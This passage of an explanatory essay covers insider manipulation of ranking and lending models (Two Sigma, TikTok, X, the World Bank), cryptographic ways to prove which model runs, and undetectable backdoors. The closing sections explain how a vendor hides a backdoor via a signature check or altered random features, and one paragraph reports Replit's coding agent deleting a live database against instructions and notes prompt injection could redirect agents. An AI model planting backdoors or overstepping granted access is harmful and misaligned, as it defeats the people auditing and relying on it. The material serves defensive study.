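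Wu's complaint about weak controls fits the SEC's findings against the firm fairly well. But it doesn't address the accusation that Wu misled the firm about what the models did and then covered up the changes, and a missing policy would be a poor excuse for that. The firm could have been negligent and Wu could also have committed fraud.

Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. The defamation case ended in 2024, and the government is trying to seize Wu's apartment in Manhattan, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). No arrest, plea or trial appears to have been reported since.

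### Approving everything that affects a decision

Two Sigma's basic mistake was to protect the code but not the parameters. Each approval should cover the exact code, parameters and settings, and a change to any of them should require new approval. The lender from earlier would have to include its 35% threshold in the approval, and a shop would have to include its manual boosts and list of blocked sellers. Under this rule, every change to a decorrelation parameter at Two Sigma from November 2021 onwards would have needed approval.

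Many models retrain every day, so nobody can approve each new set of parameters by hand. Staff can instead approve the training program, its data sources and a permitted range for the results. Any change that falls outside that range or didn't come from the training program then waits for a person's approval.

Someone also has to test the model on data its author didn't choose. Otherwise the author can tune the test, as prosecutors say Wu did, and the firm will approve a model on false evidence.

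### A reviewer who can refuse

After June 2022, a second person at Two Sigma handled each parameter change but had no duty to question it. This kind of system creates a useful record of changes but does very little to prevent harmful ones. A reviewer needs to know what the change is meant to do, see its effect on forecasts and be able to reject it. A reviewer at Two Sigma would have had an obvious question to ask, which was why a model approved for its independence from other models should now remove less of their forecasts.

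Even a mediocre reviewer helps when an insider has to make many changes. If each of 14 bad requests has an independent 30% chance of being refused, all 14 get through 0.7% of the time. But the chances aren't independent if the reviewer is a friend of the insider or signs everything, and then requiring 14 approvals protects the firm little more than requiring one. The firm can rotate reviewers and occasionally submit a harmless but plainly wrong change to see who catches it.

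Wu's point about routine repairs applies here too. If a broken data feed is losing money and approval takes three days, staff will bypass the rule. An emergency change can go live immediately, provided it expires within, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer approves it.

### Comparing live values with approved ones

A simple program can compare every live parameter with its approved value once an hour and raise an alarm when they differ. It would have caught the direct database edits at Two Sigma within an hour of the first one. The $165 million shortfall averaged nearly $8 million a month over about 21 months, so early detection would have saved a lot of money.

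The comparison with approved values offers no protection if an employee who can change the model can also edit those values or turn off the alarm, so other people have to control both. Signatures and hardware attestation can make it much harder to bypass. The comparison also wouldn't have caught changes made through the ticket system if that system recorded every completed request as approved, so those changes needed a reviewer.

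Staff should therefore check what the model does as well as which numbers it uses. In the example above, the approved model has no correlation with the existing forecast and the altered one has a correlation of 0.8. With just 25 independent forecasts, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1 ÷ √25, or 0.2, so 0.8 would stand out. This check works however the insider altered the model. According to the authorities, people at Two Sigma noticed the correlations more than a year after the changes began.

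### Pay that the employee can't inflate

According to Wu's petition, Wu's annual pay was $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022. Nobody outside the firm knows exactly how it calculated those amounts, but a bonus that rises with a model's apparent performance gives the model's author a reason to make it appear to perform better.

A better measure is how much the model improves the best combination of all the firm's forecasts. In the example, *g* alone has a correlation of 0.05 with returns. Adding *u* in the best proportion raises it to √(0.05² + 0.01²), or 0.051. Adding the altered model instead gives the same result, because the copied part contributes nothing new. The author therefore gains nothing by setting *δ* to 0, as long as somebody else calculates the measure on fresh data.

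Paying bonuses later gives a firm time to find problems, but cancelling them deters little unless the employee also faces some further loss, such as prosecution or a ban from the industry. The same applies to the forfeiture in Smith's streaming fraud. Stempel reports that, according to the SEC, Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of Wu's performance grants for 2021 and 2022 but had not recovered $17.8 million of cash bonuses. The firm therefore took back less than a third of the total.

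### Warnings that reach someone who can act

The easiest time to prevent the losses was before the modeller began making changes. Two Sigma's staff had pointed out the open database by March 2019, 32 months earlier. Removing write access from people who didn't need it, and reviewing requests from those who did, could have prevented the whole episode.

The firm's founders were in a long dispute at the time, and Two Sigma had told regulators that its management committee couldn't agree on several topics. Wu blamed the dispute for the lack of a policy. ThinkAdvisor reports that, in a March 2023 filing, the firm said the tensions affected employees' ability to carry out key engineering and research projects. This shows why a warning shouldn't depend on managers reaching agreement, though it doesn't prove that the feud delayed this repair. Each warning about a model needs a named person responsible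 for it and a deadline, after which it goes to someone outside the normal chain of command, such as an independent director.

Employees also need to be free to go to the authorities. The SEC found that Two Sigma had broken a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing staff to declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so information that led to a $90 million penalty could earn someone $9 million to $27 million. An employee who reports a rigged ranking at an online shop usually can't get such a reward unless the ranking also involves a securities violation.

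### Manual boosting at TikTok

All these controls depend on the people in charge wanting the approved model to run. An owner can change what counts as approved, appoint a different reviewer or dismiss anyone who objects. Staff may also use an official tool for a purpose that nobody approved, and outsiders can find it hard to tell this from a change the owner ordered.

In January 2023, Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that staff at TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1% to 2% of daily views. Staff had used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some had used it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them, including a spouse.

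TikTok replied that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few people in the United States could approve promotion there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in US feeds. This is compatible with the figure in the internal document, which counts views rather than videos. If both figures described the same feeds, a promoted video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. The share of videos promoted can therefore greatly understate the size of the intervention.

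Ordinary controls would work well against an employee who heats a spouse's videos. TikTok could require a second person to approve each boost, record the reason and cap the number of views. These controls would not stop the company from using heating to bargain with influencers, since the reviewers would be following company policy.

### The owner's posts at X

In February 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that engineers at Twitter, now X, had changed its recommendation model to favour its owner, Elon Musk. Musk was unhappy that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had reached far more people than Musk's own. About 80 people worked on the problem, and engineers multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000, though they later reduced the factor.

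Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 practically eliminates the model's influence on where the post ranks. Suppose a post scores 0.001 for a user who has no interest in it, while the best posts in that user's feed score 0.6. The multiplier raises the first post's score to 1, so it goes to the top of the feed.

Musk called the reporting false and said that views and likes per follower showed no unusual boost. Platformer's report is credible because it drew on employee interviews and internal documents, and because many users noticed at the time that their feeds had filled with Musk's posts. However, outsiders have never been able to inspect the live settings from that week.

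Publishing code only partly solves that problem. When Twitter released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, readers found a label that recorded whether a post's author was Musk. Engineers said the label was for collecting statistics, and removed it. Readers couldn't tell from the published code whether the label had affected rankings, because rankings also depend on parameters and settings that the company can change separately, as happened at Two Sigma.

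Statistics collected from outside a platform can be hard to interpret. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in 2024 that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from around 13 July that year, more than for the other prominent accounts they compared. On that day a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump, which would have drawn more attention to Musk even if the algorithm hadn't changed. Their result is a good reason to examine the model, but it doesn't show whether a change to the model caused the increase.

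### The French investigation

French prosecutors began investigating X in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament, according to Morales's *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* (2026). Police searched the company's Paris office on 3 February 2026, with help from the European police agency Europol. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists boosting engagement with far-right extremist content among the suspected offences. The investigation has expanded to cover sexual deepfakes made by Grok, the AI model built into X, and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material.

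Musk didn't appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May, prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In French law, formal investigation is a step before any trial. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, called for the same step against Musk in a book published in September. Her call repeats the prosecutors' position and adds no independent evidence of manipulation.

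Musk denied the initial accusations in July 2025 and called the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation". X also refused to give prosecutors its recommendation algorithm, saying the experts who would examine it were biased against the company.

The algorithm part of the X case began with a French law against tampering with data-processing systems, which is normally used against hackers. The law is hard to apply to an owner, who is usually entitled to change the system. If the courts accept the charge, they will have to say what makes an owner's change to a ranking unlawful. No court has yet found that X manipulated its algorithm illegally.

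### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The clearest evidence of pressure from above concerns the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which scored countries on how easy it was to start and run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in the data, and published the firm's findings in September 2021.

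A draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. At the time, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. According to the law firm WilmerHale, senior leaders pressed the team to improve China's position. Staff considered several changes to the method, such as counting only China's best-performing city, but instead changed some of the data on starting a business, obtaining credit and paying taxes. This raised China's score by about one point out of 100, which was enough to keep it at 78th because many countries had similar scores.

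WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers had pressed for specific changes to China's data. Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, reviewed the report and kept her on, saying the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

The Bank already had reviewers, but many of the staff who ran the index told WilmerHale they feared retaliation if they objected. A reviewer who may lose their job for refusing is little better than the Two Sigma ticket system. Staff reported irregularities internally in June 2020, more than two years after the altered ranking came out. The Bank abandoned *Doing Business* in 2021. It publishes the detailed data behind its replacement, *Business Ready*, so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Recalculating them would expose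 a false calculation, but not necessarily a false answer in the data.

### When steering is legitimate

An owner can have legitimate reasons to change a ranking. A newspaper editor chooses what goes on the front page, and a supermarket sells its best shelf space. Ranking by clicks alone is also somebody's choice, and it puts new creators at a disadvantage because nobody has had a chance to click on their work. A platform may reasonably promote emergency information, local music or its own products.

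US law gives this argument a lot of weight. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The court left open how far this extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation models in plain language, and competition law can limit how a dominant company favours itself. In 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for giving its own shopping service better placement than its rivals in search results.

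The dispute is about what users and business partners have been led to believe. A site that says it orders kettles by price is being deceptive if it moves an expensive one to the top, unless it labels that kettle as sponsored, which makes the placement advertising. The World Bank could not use this defence because it had promised to apply one published method to every country.

A company can write down who may override the model, for what purposes and by how much, then publish the policy and label the affected results. It should record the owner's overrides in the same log as everyone else's and give access to that log to someone the owner can't dismiss. Outside auditors and regulators can then compare what happened with what the company promised. An owner can still refuse all of this, so protection from a determined owner has to come from law, contracts or competition.

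Requiring several people to carry out a change also gives some protection, because any of them may disclose it. If 80 engineers each have an independent 2% chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. The risk of a leak may discourage an owner who would be embarrassed by publicity, but the change will probably be live before the news is published.

### Bribed employees and AI agents

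Outsiders can also pay an insider to make the change, which can cost less than buying thousands of fake reviews. In September 2020 US prosecutors charged six people with bribing at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. The bribes came to more than $100,000, and prosecutors valued the competitive advantage at over $100 million. They said the insiders had restored suspended products and accounts, helped to suspend competitors and leaked information about Amazon's ranking formulas. Several defendants later pleaded guilty.

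The risk of bribery depends heavily on how many people can change the ranking alone. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one would accept is 99% with 500 such employees and 5% with five. If every change requires two particular people, the chance that both would accept is 0.01%.

An AI agent that can edit code or settings poses an insider risk too, even when nobody is manipulating it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. An outsider may also be able to steer such an agent through the text it reads. A hidden instruction like the one that moved one product up a list could lead an agent with write access to change the ranking formula itself.

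The rules for employees also apply to AI agents, with a few additions. Each agent needs its own account, so that the log shows which changes it made, and access only to the settings its task requires. It can propose changes to a live model, but a person should approve them. A second copy of the same agent is a poor reviewer, because text that misled the first may also mislead the second. Agents can submit proposals faster than a person can review them, so the system should limit how many they submit each day.

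## Proving that the approved model is the one running

Customers, auditors and regulators have to take the operator's word that the approved model is making the decisions, even when strict rules limit who may change it. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with evidence. This evidence ranges from a list of files, which takes the least work to produce, to a mathematical proof about a single score, which takes the most.

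### A manifest of everything that affects a decision

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, often 64 characters long. Changing one digit in the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A manifest lists files with their hashes. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one that gives each file's path and hash, and a talk at SciPy (2025) extended the idea to datasets.

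The invented lender's manifest should cover the code, the parameters (−3, 0.8 and 4), the 35% threshold and the file of past loans. Anyone who has the files and the manifest can check that they match in about the time it takes to read the files.

If the lender publishes the manifest, a rival could work out short settings such as the threshold. They could hash every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which result matches the hash of the threshold file. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

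A code release can leave out parts of the live system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code that X had published by September 2025. They found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. Some settings appear in the code only as defaults that X can override elsewhere, such as the factor of 0.75 that scales down posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

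They also found 36 references to missing parameters in old code that the current system no longer runs. A reader who missed this could have accused X of still using a mechanism it had dropped.

In May, xAI (2026) published a runnable version of X's rewritten recommender, with a pre-trained model. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X published ranking weights in August that lowered the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Outsiders still can't tell whether the live system uses the new value.

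### Signing the manifest

An insider who can alter a parameter file may also be able to alter the manifest. A digital signature makes changes to the manifest detectable. The signer computes the signature from the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a free tool for this, announced in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). The tool works with models of any format and size. According to the description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version, it checks the signature and then recomputes every file's hash. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an identity such as an email account. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's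 Kaggle are adopting the standard.

A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key or account signed exactly these files. This is useful because, as OpenSSF points out, different teams often train and deploy a model. The signature doesn't show that the signer examined the files or that the live system loaded them. The reviewer should hold the key, because a model's author who can sign alone can approve a bad change without review.

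### Public logs

A company could sign two manifests, show one to an auditor and run the other. To make this harder, it can promise to use only manifests that appear in a public append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can quietly change or delete old ones.

Such a log usually hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry changes that final hash, so anyone who kept a copy of the final hash will notice. To prove that the log contains a particular manifest, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that manifest to the final hash. In a log of a million entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Sigstore keeps a log of signing events, and the OpenSSF tool checks the proof automatically.

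The log can contain only hashes, so the lender reveals when it changed its model but not how. An owner who orders a change overnight must either leave a public entry or run an unlisted model. But someone has to monitor the log, and the monitors have to compare what they see in case the log's operator shows them different versions. The log also can't show which of the listed models is running.

### Training the model again

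A hash identifies a parameter file but doesn't show that the file came from the listed data. An auditor can check that by repeating the training and comparing the results. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) notes that this requires the data, the final parameters and the random seed, which is the number that determines the program's random choices. The method therefore suits an internal auditor better than the public, and it takes as much computation as another training run.

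Reproducing a model's exact parameters is hard because computers round numbers. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and may add them in whichever order they finish, so two untampered runs can round differently. Training then compounds those differences over thousands of steps. Different chips or software versions cause the same problem.

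Even a tiny difference in the parameters gives a completely different hash. To avoid such differences, the operator can fix the order of every sum and use the same software and type of chip, though this is usually slower. Alternatively, the auditor can accept parameters that are nearly the same, but an insider might hide a deliberate change within that tolerance.

### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which code and model a machine has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

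The auditor sends the machine a new random number. The processor hashes the program it has loaded, then signs that hash together with the random number, using a key that the auditor can trace to the chip's maker. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the signed manifest. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't replay an old response.

The model runs at close to its normal speed, so a company can use attestation for every decision. However, the processor may measure only what it loads at the start. If the program later fetches parameters from a database, it must compare their hash with the one in the manifest and stop if they differ.

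### The 2025 attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. The processors encrypt data in memory, but they always encrypt the same value at the same address the same way. An attacker can therefore learn what known values look like when encrypted and recognise them later.

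WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used this weakness to build a dictionary of encrypted values. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses to read and change protected data. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory and could expose Intel's attestation keys, as Intel acknowledges.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to newer servers with DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), equipment costing less than $1,000 extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false report about any software. The researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level (*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*). They also showed how to run AI models without protection while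 passing Nvidia's check on its graphics processors.

The attacker needs physical access to the server. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's core and takes three minutes. *Physical integrity* puts the time at about 15 minutes.

Intel (2025) replied that its protection was never meant to cover this type of physical attack. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. Their position is defensible given what the products promise, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who wants proof from a server's owner.

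Attestation still helps a lender guard against an employee who can log in remotely but can't enter the data centre. It is much weaker evidence when a platform runs its own servers and wants to convince the public that it hasn't rigged the ranking, because the platform has the physical access that the attack requires. The platform could put those servers in a building that someone else guards, but users would then have to trust whoever guards it.

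Some earlier attacks needed no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protections, and a 2025 flaw that let attackers load malicious low-level code onto AMD chips. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with an update, so an auditor should also check that the machine has the latest one.

### Proving one output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. For a given input and output, the operator then proves that the committed parameters produce that output from that input. *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for Twitter's ranking model shortly after the company released its code.

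The operator has to rewrite the model as a very large set of equations. Nobody wants to check them all, so the proof combines them into polynomials that a verifier can test at random points. Many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, explain. Suppose the operator claims that

*h*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*

adds up to 9 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

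The operator adds up the two cases for *y* and sends the result, 7*x* + 1. The verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. The verifier then picks a random *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 36. The operator sends *h*(5, *y*) = 10 + 16*y*, whose values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 also add up to 36. Finally, the verifier picks a random *y*, say 3, and confirms that *h*(5, 3) is 58, which is the value of 10 + 16*y* at *y* = 3.

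An operator who claimed a total of 10 would need a false first formula, such as 8*x* + 1. This formula agrees with the true one only at *x* = 0, so the false claim passes the first round only if the verifier picks 0. Real systems choose from an enormous range of numbers, so this is practically impossible. With *m* variables, the verifier can check a sum of 2^*m* terms in only *m* rounds. Commitments and random masks keep the parameters hidden.

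### What the proofs cost

*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Kang's group, measured the proving overhead for Twitter's ranking model, which has 48 million parameters. The table compares this with other measurements. The hardware differs, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Output | Source | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| One score from Twitter's ranking model | Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | 358.7 s |
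| One score from a small version of DLRM, Facebook's recommender design | Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | 34.4 s |
| 64 tokens (word pieces) with GPT-2, using an earlier method | Sanjaya and colleagues | 147.7 s |

Checking a proof is far cheaper. It took 22 milliseconds for the Twitter model, and the proof was under 7 kilobytes.

GPT-2 produced its response in 0.095 seconds, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. Sanjaya and colleagues made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the model into parts, proving them in parallel and linking them with shared commitments. If that speed-up applied to the same response, the proof would still take about 22 seconds on a machine with 192 cores.

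Proving times have fallen further for other models. VGG-16, an image classifier, took 637 seconds per image in Chen and colleagues' tests, while a newer system needs 2.2 seconds, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The same system takes 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model by current standards. None of these newer results is for a recommender, so it is uncertain how long proving a Twitter score would take now.

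At the 2024 speed, proving every score behind a feed would be impractical. X's system considers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the feed, and proving all their scores would take one 32-core machine about a week.

Kang and colleagues therefore suggest spot checks. A user who suspects X is hiding a post could request proofs for that post and the ones above it. Twenty proofs would take about two hours.

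An auditor could also choose scores at random. If the platform uses an unapproved model for a share *s* of its scores, *k* checks will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

which is 95% for *s* = 1% and *k* = 300. Those 300 proofs would take about 30 hours on one machine, or $60 if it rents for $2 an hour. The platform has to commit to its scores before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Random checks will probably miss a change that affects a single account, so the auditor should also pick suspicious cases.

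Waiwitlikhit and colleagues priced a similar audit on a small MovieLens recommender. It compared one film with a random sample of others to estimate its true rank. Placing the film to within 5 percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while 1 point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The sample sizes match the standard formula

*N* = ln(2 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²)

with a margin *ε* of 0.05 or 0.01 and a chance of error *δ* of at most 10%. Making the margin five times smaller therefore costs 25 times as much.

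They also produced proofs of the training itself, using whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding problem. An audit that trained the MovieLens model twice, to see how a change would affect recommendations, cost $8,456. This is affordable for a dataset of 900,188 ratings, but a large platform has far more data. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops proofs of training for XGBoost models.

The proof covers only the calculation the operator included. Kang and colleagues left out the other parts of Twitter's system, so a multiplier applied after the ranking model, like the one Platformer reported for Musk's posts, would not invalidate any proof. The operator also has to disclose the model's structure, though not its parameters, and somebody has to check that the equations describe the model.

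Commercial use has barely begun. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered such proofs, which it rates as still needing research and development. One small-scale exception is Giza's recommender for the news site Rekt News. Giza says readers' browsers can verify a proof for each recommendation.

### A parameter changes after approval

Suppose the lender approves its model, and an employee then changes the weight on late payments from 0.8 to 0.4. For the applicant with one late payment, $18,000 of debt and an income of $40,000, the model now estimates a 31% chance of default instead of 40%, and the applicant gets the loan. The employee can edit the parameter file but can't sign a manifest.

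| Check | Manifest covers everything | Manifest covers code only |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes | Parameter file doesn't match | Everything matches |
| Verify the signature | Valid, but only for the old file | Valid |
| Read the public log | No entry for the new file | No entry expected |
| Repeat the training | Result doesn't match the live file | Reveals the change only if the auditor can identify the right data |
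| Attestation | Reveals the change if the program hashes its parameters | Reports the approved code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Fails against the approved commitment | No approved commitment to test against |

If the manifest covered only code, the lender could pass almost every check while running the altered model. Two Sigma left this gap when it protected its code but not its parameter database.

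The full manifest helps only if somebody compares it with the live system. If the lender verifies the files once and then copies them to a server, the employee can change the copy. The program should therefore check the parameters whenever it loads them, and the auditor should request attestation or proofs at unpredictable times.

If the employee could also sign manifests, the altered file would pass the hash and signature checks. But the log would still contain a new entry that no reviewer had approved, and repeating the training would give a weight near 0.8.

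### Approved models can still be bad

All these checks establish which model ran, but not whether it should have been approved. If fake accounts poisoned the training data before the lender or shop hashed it, the manifest accurately records the poisoned data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their proofs don't protect against data poisoning. A model with a hidden backdoor also passes every check if the backdoor was already there when the reviewer approved it.

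The inputs have the same problem. A proof can show that an income of $46,000 leads to an approval, but not that the applicant earns $46,000.

Proofs can establish some properties of a hidden model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes how to prove that a fixed model achieved its stated test results. *FairZK* (2025) proves that a model meets a mathematical definition of fairness. Proving this took 3 milliseconds for a small model on one public dataset. How informative either kind of proof is depends on the test or definition it uses.

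### Signatures that have to last

Lenders may need to show years later which model refused an applicant, so a signature must stay hard to forge for that long. Model signatures and attestation commonly use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Many zero-knowledge proofs, including those for Twitter's model, also rely on elliptic-curve cryptography.

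Replacements already exist, and governments are urging organisations to switch early. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published a standard for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that should resist quantum computers.

A company that keeps signed manifests should therefore plan to sign them again with a scheme such as ML-DSA while the old signatures are still trustworthy. It should also keep dated copies of the public log's final hash. If someone later learns to forge the old signatures, the company can still use those copies to show that a forged manifest wasn't in the log at the time.

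## Hidden backdoors and the limits of tamper resistance

A backdoor is hidden behaviour triggered by a secret change to the input. Checking that the running model is the one the buyer approved can't reveal a backdoor that was already there at approval, so the buyer has to examine the model itself. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical examination, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

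### The bank that buys its loan model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back. But the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that makes the model approve the loan. It can then sell this service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

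Formally, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and produces a key, and the other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from one that the vendor trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible input.

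### A signature hidden in the application

In the simplest construction, the vendor adds a digital signature check that runs alongside the ordinary model. The check treats one part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and gives the answer the vendor wants. Otherwise the ordinary model decides, as it will for practically every genuine application.

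At a common level of security, someone without the private key has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing a valid signature. A bank that tried a billion altered applications every second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of triggering the backdoor. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help either, so the company's customers can't copy the method and resell it.

The bank example leaves out the fact that the signature has to fit in the model's input. Typical signatures take up several hundred bits, while a loan amount of up to $40,000, written in cents, has only about 22. If the vendor shortened the signature to 20 bits, a tester could try all of the roughly one million possibilities. A lender can reduce the available space further by rounding amounts to the nearest $100 and putting addresses into a standard format. A recommendation model that reads hundreds of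 clicks, or a scoring model that reads free text, gives the vendor much more room for a signature.

### Hiding from someone who can read the parameters

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. One with white-box access can also read the model's parameters and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that a backdoor is harder to hide from a white-box auditor, who can run every black-box test and more.

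The signature backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from black-box auditors. Someone who reads the model might recognise the signature check, but without the key they still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

To hide from white-box auditors, Goldwasser and colleagues used a type of model called random Fourier features. It computes many cosines of random mixtures of the input *x*, then decides by the sign of a weighted sum:

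sum of *w*ᵢ × cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The vendor draws the mixtures *g*ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest vendor draws the mixtures from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret list of numbers *s*. Adding *s* to the input then shifts every *g*ᵢ · *x* by about a half plus a whole number, which changes the sign of every cosine because cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*).

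Suppose three cosines are 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, with weights of 1, 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 0.9. After the vendor adds the key, the sum is about −0.9, which reverses the decision.

The vendor uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to tell the altered mixtures from ordinary random ones, which is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

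| Backdoor | Models covered | Hidden from | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Auditors who can only query the model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one layer of random cosine features | Auditors who can read everything | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU | Networks with one layer of random units that output zero for negative inputs | Auditors who can read everything | It is hard to find a tightly connected group planted in a random network |

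Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers have tried for decades to refute the first, and every secure digital signature depends on it.

### How far the proofs reach

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs from 2022 apply only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box backdoors to larger networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use. Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, study backdoors in modern image classifiers.

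*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the random Fourier backdoor can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. So the backdoor gives the vendor no special power, though it is still undetectable.

Their own backdoor does give the vendor such power, and works in networks with many layers. It has the opposite effect, making two different inputs produce almost the same output. For instance, the key holder might alter the facts in a fraudulent payment with almost no change in its score. The backdoor requires a first layer that compresses *n* input numbers into *m* with a fixed random matrix, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

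If a network compresses *n* numbers into *m*, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with an advantage of at most √(*m* ÷ *n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that limit is 0.1. The key's advantage over the best anyone can do without it grows roughly as 2^(*n* ÷ *m*), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in this example. An honestly trained network of this type also contains pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. Even if an auditor found such a pair, it wouldn't prove that the vendor had planted it.

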